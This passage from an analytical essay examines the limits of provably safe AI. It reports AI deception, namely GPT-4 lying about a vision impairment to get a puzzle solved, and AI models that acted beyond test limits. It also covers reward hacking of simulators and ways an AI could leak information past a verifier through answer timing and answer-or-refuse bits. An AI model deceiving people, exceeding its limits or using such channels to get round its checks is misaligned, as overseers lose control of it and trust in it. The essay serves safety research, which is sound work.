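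Dickson also asked how a buyer could know that a machine is the one described in the proof, with no hidden changes to its circuits. Ammann answers that cryptography can tie a proof to a particular system and show that nobody has altered it, but concedes that this works only if people can trust the hardware. A cryptographic check can confirm which software a computer is running, but confirming that every transistor matches the design still depends on factory tests and inspection.

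### Can anyone overapproximate human psychology?

Ammann had written that the approach was meant for AI systems that might be able to understand and exploit human psychology. A commenter who broadly agreed with Hatfield-Dodds asked how anyone would produce a sound overapproximation of human psychology.

Such a model would have to include every way a person might react to each message. If it excludes no reactions, any message might lead to disaster, and the verifier has to block them all. To exclude a reaction, the designers would need evidence that no message could cause it, even one from a system more persuasive than any human.

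Another commenter suggested an approach based on Ammann's post. The model would assume that nobody can manipulate a person with fewer than N bits of information. The system would then answer a question only if the verifier can prove that the answer is the only correct one. The answer might be long, but the AI system could choose only whether to give it, and that choice carries one bit.

This is an ingenious way to avoid modelling the mind, but the same commenter listed serious gaps in it. Nobody knows a safe value of N, and the bits add up, since 20 choices between answering and not answering are enough to pick out one of about a million messages. The AI system might also send information through the timing of its answers. If it could choose among a thousand distinguishable moments, each answer would carry about ten more bits. A machine model that leaves out timing would not capture this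 channel, just as it does not capture Spectre.

Nobody in the exchange produced the model that the first commenter had asked for. Ammann conceded that the approach is poorly suited to chatbots and to problems that depend on what particular individuals do, and recommended it for areas where the science is well understood, such as electricity grids and supply chains. Hatfield-Dodds replied that advocates describe narrow, well-understood uses when they discuss feasibility, but the dangers of AI in general when they discuss importance. This is a fair criticism of Tegmark and Omohundro's "only path" claim, but less fair of Ammann, who said that the approach does not address every risk from AI.

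In a comment under Ammann's post, Hatfield-Dodds also praised runtime monitoring, but added that nobody who believed in the guarantee would need it. This is mistaken, because a conditional guarantee gives people a good reason to keep checking the condition. The remark is partly fair as a criticism of the name, though. A researcher who works on the approach admitted in the same discussion that "guaranteed" is a misnomer if the method is one imperfect layer among several. In this researcher's view, the method's real merit is that it confines errors to two gaps, one between the model and the world and the other between the specification and what people want.

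As a test of the dispute, Hatfield-Dodds offered to bet that nobody would produce a mechanical lock with a valid proof that it cannot be picked. The proposed terms required a verified design and at least three working copies by the end of 2026, and experts would then have a year to try to open one. A lock has few parts and simple physics, but proving that it cannot be picked requires a model of everything a lock-picker might do.

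### What cheaper proofs change

Dickson granted that AI would help with proofs, but thought that the greatest difficulties come earlier, in writing the model and the specification. If overcoming those difficulties requires a superhuman AI, its help would come too late.

The first half of this forecast came true quickly. Tegmark (2025) reported in *Provably Safe AI* that AI's success rate at verifying programs had risen from 68% to 96% in a year. Writing a program together with its proof was harder. On the more than 12,000 tasks in *Benchmarks for AI-assisted Formal Verification*, language models succeeded on 82% of those in the programming language Dafny, 44% in Verus (a tool for programs written in Rust) and 27% in Lean. In December 2025, Kleppmann forecast in *Prediction* that AI would turn formal verification from a fringe pursuit into an ordinary part of software engineering. AI systems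 also prove mathematical theorems in Lean, and a computer can check the proofs.

These results all concern the second line of the overapproximation argument, Model ⊆ Safe, or its equivalent in pure mathematics. In the benchmark, the AI was given the specification and had to supply the rest. Mathematical theorems don't depend on a physical environment, so even a perfect record in mathematics would not show that an AI can tell whether a tank's inflow will stay below 2 cm a second.

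Proofs that take little effort can still help with the environment model indirectly. An engineer can ask for the weakest assumption under which the requirement still follows. For the tank with its threshold at 90 cm, that assumption is an inflow of at most 4.5 cm a second, so nobody has to show that the inflow is exactly 2 cm a second. The engineer can also repeat the proof for a hundred variations of the model to find out which assumptions matter enough to measure, or prove everything again on the day the pump changes. Few projects could do this when each proof took months.

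Software that can produce a proof in minutes can also produce one from convenient assumptions just as quickly. A company might then collect valid certificates that all depend on an assumption that nobody has checked.

The evidence that AI can build good environment models is weaker. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest having language models write these models as readable programs, and expect accurate prediction to be one of the main difficulties. They also warn that models learned from data often make wrong predictions with high confidence in new situations. Ammann cites WorldCoder, which writes a program describing its surroundings and improves it by interacting with them. That method suits settings where mistakes do little harm, but it would have been no use to the designers of a missile defence, who could not test their model in a real war. Ammann's other evidence, progress in mathematics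 and programming, mostly concerns proofs.

Ammann would keep people in charge of the modelling and use AI to suggest additions and look for counterexamples. If AI systems wrote the whole model, their mistakes, or a deliberate omission by one of them, could end up in the assumptions behind every later proof. People would then have to read the models, and making proofs easier to produce does not speed up that reading.

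### ARIA's programme

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) set up a programme called Safeguarded AI to find out whether Guaranteed Safe AI works in practice. Dalrymple led it at first, and Ammann is now its director. ARIA's original plan was to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would use scientific models and proofs to reduce the risks of other AI systems. One part of the programme would create a language for writing environment models and specifications, and software for checking proofs. A second would use advanced AI to help experts model complicated real-world processes. A third would apply the results, and ARIA's page *Safeguarded AI* mentions energy networks, clinical trials and telecommunications as possible uses.

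The second part was aimed most directly at the world-model gap, and ARIA had intended to give a non-profit organisation £18 million to carry it out. ARIA then moved away from its original plan for that part, expanded the work on languages and proof-checking tools, and shifted the main focus of the applications to cybersecurity. ARIA says that its core mission, a mathematical toolkit for making AI trustworthy, has not changed, and names microelectronics as another likely early application. In September 2026, ARIA's *Funded projects* still listed the programme as active, with funding open.

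Critics had asked above all for a working demonstration. In a comment on Ammann's post in early 2025, one defender conceded that there was no compelling demonstration yet, but pointed out that the proposal was less than a year old and that ARIA-funded projects should serve as tests. The new applications will test the proofs and tools more than the environment models, because a chip or a server interacts mainly with other things that people designed, and its makers can often say exactly which inputs it will accept.

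Security proofs still need a model of the environment. Omohundro wrote that proofs about software are enough if an attacker can get in only through the intended digital channels. That assumption excludes someone who can open the case, heat the chip or bribe a technician. A proof that covers such an attacker needs a model of the physical device and of what the attacker can do to it.

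## When an AI system's own search finds what the models leave out

An attacker who opens the case or heats the chip is looking for something the designers' models leave out. An AI system can find such things with no attacker involved and no instruction to defeat a proof, just by comparing many possible actions and choosing the one with the best predicted result.

### Why the best-looking option disappoints

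Suppose an AI system plans how to fill the water tank. It uses an environment model to predict the peak water level under each of 1,000 schedules, then picks the schedule with the lowest prediction. Every schedule would really take the water to 101 cm, just over the rim. The prediction errors are independent and normally distributed, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1 cm, so about 95% of the predictions are within 2 cm of the truth. But the chosen schedule's predicted peak is only about 97.8 cm on average, so it appears to leave about 2 cm to spare when it would actually overflow the tank.

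The system picks this schedule because its error is unusually large. If Φ(x) is the chance that one option is overrated by less than x, the chance that all n options are overrated by less than x is Φ(x)ⁿ. For x = 2, Φ(x) is 97.7%, so with 100 options the chance is 0.977¹⁰⁰, or only about 10%.

| Equally good options | Chance that at least one is overrated by more than 2 | Average overrating of the best-looking option |
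|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3% | 0 |
| 10 | 21% | 1.5 |
| 100 | 90% | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | Practically 100% | 3.2 |

*The optimizer's curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that people who choose the option with the highest estimated value should expect to be disappointed on average, even if no estimate is biased. The disappointment shrinks as the options' true values move further apart, and this still holds in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007), which replaced some faulty figures. If the true values vary as much as the errors do, about half of the chosen option's apparent advantage is real.

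The problem is worse when the model's errors are larger for some schedules than for others. Suppose 900 of the schedules resemble past use of the tank, and the model's errors on them have a standard deviation of 0.5 cm. The other 100 are unusual, and the errors on them have a standard deviation of 2 cm. This model is more accurate than the first by the usual measure, with a root-mean-square error of 0.8 cm instead of 1 cm. But it overrates the best-looking familiar schedule by about 1.6 cm and the best-looking unusual one by about 5 cm, so the system almost always picks an unusual one. An engineer who tested the model on randomly chosen schedules would correctly report that it was accurate on average.

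### Agents that exploit a simulator

Researchers have seen this for years in reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and error to get a high score. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 cases of AI systems that surprised their makers. In one from 2020, two teams played hide-and-seek in a physics simulator. The seekers learned to stand on a box and ride it over the hiders' walls, because the simulator let them push themselves along even when they weren't touching the ground. The hiders learned to push a ramp into a corner at just the right angle, so that it passed through the wall and out of the game.

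People had written that simulator by hand. In 2018 David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained an agent inside a neural network that had learned to imitate the video game Doom, where monsters throw fireballs at the player. The agent learned to move in a way that kept the simulated monsters from shooting, and sometimes made a fireball vanish as it formed. Fireballs don't vanish in the real game, so a high score in the learned model didn't carry over to it. Ha and Schmidhuber explained that such an agent reaches situations unlike the training data, where the model is wrong.

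Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, measured how the damage grows as the search continues. They used published environment models that predict what a camera will see after a series of actions. The usual planner tries 300 action sequences, keeps the 30 with the best predicted results, tries 300 more like those, and repeats this for 30 rounds. They ran each round's plan in the simulator that the model was meant to imitate. Two of the three tasks were to steer through a door between two rooms, and the third was to move a cube with a robot arm.

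| Task | Highest success rate in any round | Success rate after 30 rounds | Problems solved in some round that the last plan failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wall (two rooms) | 56% | 39% | 52% |
| Cube (robot arm) | 68% | 64% | 16% |
| TwoRoom (two rooms) | 80% | 77% | 7% |

On the Wall task, the success rate peaked after 11 rounds. Doubling the search from 30 rounds to 60 brought it down to 28%, even though the predicted results kept improving. On average, 85% of a predicted difference between two candidate plans was real after 10 rounds, but only 44% was after 20. The predicted result was also almost useless for telling the plans that had gone wrong from those that still worked.

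Tian and colleagues traced the Wall failures to a fault in the data. In the images, the moving object travelled two units for each unit of action, but the recorded positions changed by only one. The model learned both rates and passed its usual accuracy test. The planner then chose plans whose actions were too large, because they worked only at the incorrect rate from the recorded positions. Correcting the positions and retraining raised the final success rate to 82%.

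Of 13 combinations of model, task and planner, seven lost between 14% and 68% of the problems they had solved, but the other six lost at most 8%. Planning again after every few actions helps, because the system sees where it has ended up. On the Wall task, a shorter search and a second plan gave a success rate of 88%. *Dream-MPC* (2026) found only small differences between predicted and actual scores on one simulated task, probably because its planner looked only a short way ahead and planned again at every step. Replanning works when the system can recover from its first mistake.

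Robot controllers trained inside models that generate video have the same problem. In *WoVR*, Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) show a grasp that succeeds in the generated video and fails on the real robot. Such errors grow because the model builds each new frame on frames it generated earlier, and because the controller changes during training until its actions no longer resemble the ones the model learned from. Jiang and colleagues started many generated runs close to the critical moment, so fewer errors could build up. They also retrained the model on new runs by the changed controller. On a standard set of simulated tasks, controllers trained on very few demonstrations initially succeeded 40.5% of the time. Training inside an earlier video model raised that rate to 50.9%, while the new method raised it to 69.5% using the same number of recorded runs.

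So better models and fresh data reduce the problem, but a theorem limits how far they can go. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls a model exploitable if it ranks one policy above another when reality ranks them the other way round. The theorem covers systems with finitely many states and actions, whose policies can vary the probability of each action smoothly. In such systems, any model that doesn't rank all policies exactly as reality does is exploitable, apart from trivial cases in which all policies score the same. If every small policy change that improves the result in the model also improves it in reality, the two rank all policies alike. Otherwise, some small change improves one result and worsens the other, so the model ranks the policies before and after that change in the wrong order. The theorem doesn't establish how large the reversal is, and many reversals may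 be too small to matter.

### Circuits that were not doing logic

All these agents searched inside a model and found successes that existed only there. A search run on a physical device can instead find real effects that are missing from the device's model.

Thompson (1996), in *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, used a chip made of cells that software can rewire. Each cell is designed to compute a simple logical function. The task was to tell a tone of 1,000 cycles a second from one of 10,000, using 100 cells and no clock. That is hard because a cell reacts within a few billionths of a second, while the slower tone repeats only every thousandth of a second. The search went as follows:

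1. Generate 50 random strings of 1,800 bits, each describing one way of wiring the cells.
2. Load each string into the real chip, play both tones and score how much the average output voltage differs between them.
3. Keep the best string, and make 49 new ones by recombining high-scoring strings and flipping a few bits.
4. Repeat.

After about 4,100 rounds the circuit worked perfectly. Thompson wrote that the gates were "not being used to 'do' logic". Only 32 cells contributed, and some of those had no connected path to the output. In the chip's digital description, a cell like that cannot affect the result. But when Thompson held these cells at a constant value, the circuit worked less well. The cells may have affected their neighbours through the shared power supply or electromagnetic fields.

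Bevier, Smith and Young were right that a physical gate stays very close to its Boolean function, but only in circuits that people design by the usual rules. Thompson's search did not follow those rules, so it reopened a gap between machine and model that decades of engineering had nearly closed, even though no part of the chip was faulty.

*The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes a similar search for an oscillator, a circuit that produces a steady alternating signal. The circuit had ten transistors and none of the capacitors that normally set the timing. Half of the 20 runs succeeded, but nobody could say exactly how the circuits worked. Swapping the transistors for nominally identical ones changed the frequency by as much as 30%. A simulation that included all the stray capacitance the researchers expected did not oscillate.

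Some circuits got high scores without oscillating steadily. They were radio receivers that used the copper tracks on the circuit board as an aerial and amplified signals from computers elsewhere in the laboratory. An error in the requirement contributed, because the score rewarded any strong output, even noise, to give the search a starting point. In earlier experiments, some circuits had stopped working when someone unplugged the oscilloscope that was measuring them. Some of the oscillators stopped when someone disconnected a soldering iron on a nearby bench, so even a correct list of every transistor could have left out something they needed to work.

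These were tiny circuits, and the search controlled their wiring. An AI program on an ordinary processor chooses instructions, not connections between transistors, and the chip is designed to behave digitally whatever instructions it runs. That makes similar discoveries much harder, but the Spectre attacks showed that a program can still use physical effects, such as timing, that the processor's description leaves out.

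Search also makes a clean test record weaker evidence that faults will be rare in use. By the 3/N rule, three million random inputs without an error put a chip's fault rate below about one in a million. But if one input in a million triggers a fault, a search through three million random inputs has about a 95% chance of finding one that does. If the fault improves the score, the system will then use that input every time, so the fault becomes common in use even though it is still just as rare among possible inputs.

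### When the computer is part of the environment

In the tank's first overflow, another job held up the processor and delayed the control loop. Suppose that job was the AI system's own search for a better schedule. Planning would be hardest when the tank was nearly full, so the search would use the most processor time just when the loop had to run promptly.

The water still reaches 101 cm, but it is no longer clear which gap explains this. The loop ran late, which contradicts the machine model. But the AI system's behaviour caused the delay, and the environment model is supposed to predict the effects of that behaviour. Once a system can affect the computer that runs it, a statement such as "memory keeps its contents" is also a claim about what the system will do. The two gaps then merge, and factory tests of the processor can't establish whether the claim is true.

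Dharna and colleagues describe a case from the combat game StarCraft II in which researchers wanted agents to learn to command small armies. The agents' scores rose, but they had only learned to leave the area in which they had control. The game's own program, a fairly good player, then took over and fought for them. The agents had found a way to win by using a program that the researchers had treated as part of the experimental equipment.

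A test environment depends on the same kind of assumption. Its designers intend that nothing the AI system does inside will affect anything outside. Whether the environment is isolated depends on cables, network settings, passwords and the people who look after them. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), both OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in 2026 that AI models had acted beyond the intended limits of tests; in Anthropic's case, this followed a misunderstanding with a testing partner that left the test environment connected to the internet. A proof about the software inside an environment would still be valid if somebody had left that environment connected.

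### People who respond to the system

People can also make an environment model false by reacting to what the system does. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* compares exploitation with a problem the economist Robert Lucas described in economic policy models in 1976. When a government bases a rule on an estimate of how people behave, people adapt to the rule and the estimate stops being true.

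An invented traffic example shows why more data may not help. A main road always takes 20 minutes. A side street takes 10 minutes, plus one minute for every 50 extra cars an hour. A navigation service studies a year of traffic, correctly finds that the side street takes 10 minutes, and sends 1,000 cars an hour down it. The side street now takes 30 minutes. The service updates its model and sends everyone back to the main road, which makes the side street fast again. Each model was accurate until the service acted on it. For its predictions to stay true, the service has to include the effect of its own advice. If it sends 500 cars an hour down the side street, both routes take 20 minutes.

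The drivers in this example follow a simple rule. Real people may try to outwit the system, stop checking its work or learn to ignore its warnings, and records from before the system was in use contain none of these reactions.

An AI system can also get people to do what it can't do itself. Websites use visual puzzles to keep programs out, on the assumption that whoever solves the puzzle is the one who wants to get in. Dharna and colleagues recount a safety test of OpenAI's GPT-4 in which a worker hired to solve one of these puzzles asked whether the customer was a robot. GPT-4 answered that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle. The researchers had suggested hiring someone and carried out the steps themselves, so this was not an independent plan, but GPT-4 did make up the excuse. An environment model that includes the puzzle but leaves out people who might solve it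 for the system is wrong about who can get past it.

### Bounds that hold for every action

The standard reply is that search can't invalidate a worst-case bound. If the environment model is a sound overapproximation, a proof that every outcome it allows is safe applies however the system chose its action. In the tank example, suppose the true peak is never more than 4 cm above the predicted peak for any schedule. A rule that accepts only schedules with a predicted peak of 96 cm or less then keeps the water at or below 100 cm, no matter how many schedules the system tries.

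The logic is right, but it requires a bound that holds for every option, and many bounds on prediction error hold only for most of them. With normal errors and a standard deviation of 1 cm, an allowance of 1.6 cm is enough for 95% of schedules. The best-looking of 1,000 schedules is overrated by 3.2 cm on average, so it is usually among the other 5%. To be 95% confident about all 1,000 schedules at once, the engineers need an allowance of 3.9 cm, and for a million schedules they need 5.3 cm. The allowance grows slowly with the number of schedules, but the calculation relies on errors that are independent and normally distributed. The wrong distances in the Wall data did not meet either condition. They affected every plan in the same direction, and they affected plans with larger actions more.

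Worst-case errors also add up over time. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* gives an exact limit on how far ahead a system can safely plan. Suppose each step earns between 0 and 1 point. Let δ be the largest difference, for any state and action, between the probabilities that the model and reality give to what happens next. Let ε be the size of reversal that the designers will accept. The safe number of steps is

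H = ½ × [1 + ε + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)].

Within H steps, one policy can't score more than ε points higher in the model while the other scores more than ε points higher in reality. With ε = 1 and δ = 1%, H is ½ × (2 + √400) = 11 steps. With δ = 0.01%, it is 101. To plan about ten times as far ahead, the designers need a model whose worst-case error, not just its average error, is a hundred times smaller.

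A bound is most likely to hold up under search if it rests on something the system can't change. A limit on inflow based on the inlet pipe's width and the highest possible water pressure holds for every filling schedule, because no schedule can widen the pipe. A limit based on a year of readings is less reliable, because the readings come from schedules that people chose. The evolved circuits show how hard it can be to know what a system can't change. A sound model of Thompson's chip would have had to allow neighbouring cells to affect one another without being connected, and with enough such allowances we could prove hardly anything about the chip's behaviour.

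### Fewer outputs, fewer mistakes to find

A second reply is to restrict the system to a narrow set of outputs, which leaves it less to exploit. In the first table, cutting the number of options from 1,000 to 10 reduces the average overrating only from 3.2 to 1.5. A bigger advantage of a short list is that engineers can test every option on it. Testing ten schedules with 300 real runs each takes 3,000 runs, which is feasible, and the engineers then no longer depend on the model to compare them.

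Restricting single actions is less effective than restricting whole plans. Tian and colleagues limited every action to the range found in the training data. On the Wall task, the share of solved problems that the planner later lost fell from 52% to 37%. On the Cube task, it stayed at 16%, and overall success fell slightly, from 64% to 61%. Only 3% of Cube actions had been outside the range before the limit, so the failing plans mostly combined ordinary actions in sequences that the model predicted wrongly. Each plan had 25 actions, so even with only two settings per action there would be 2²⁵ possible plans, or more than 33 million.

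The tank's valve can only be open or shut, and the proof covers every sequence of commands because the environment model assumes that the past matters only through the current water level. An AI system's search can also find commands that violate this assumption. To exploit small changes in the price of electricity, the system might open and shut the valve every few seconds, thousands of times a day. No attendant ever did that, and a worn valve may not shut within a second. The designers could limit the system to one change every ten minutes, or 144 a day, with an exception for emergency closing, and then ask the manufacturer whether the valve can withstand that.

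But designers can restrict only the outputs they have thought of. The AI system delayed the control loop by using processor time, which nobody had listed as an output. It sent no forbidden command to the valve. Running the valve program on its own processor would prevent that delay, and giving that processor its own power supply would remove another connection between the program and the AI system.
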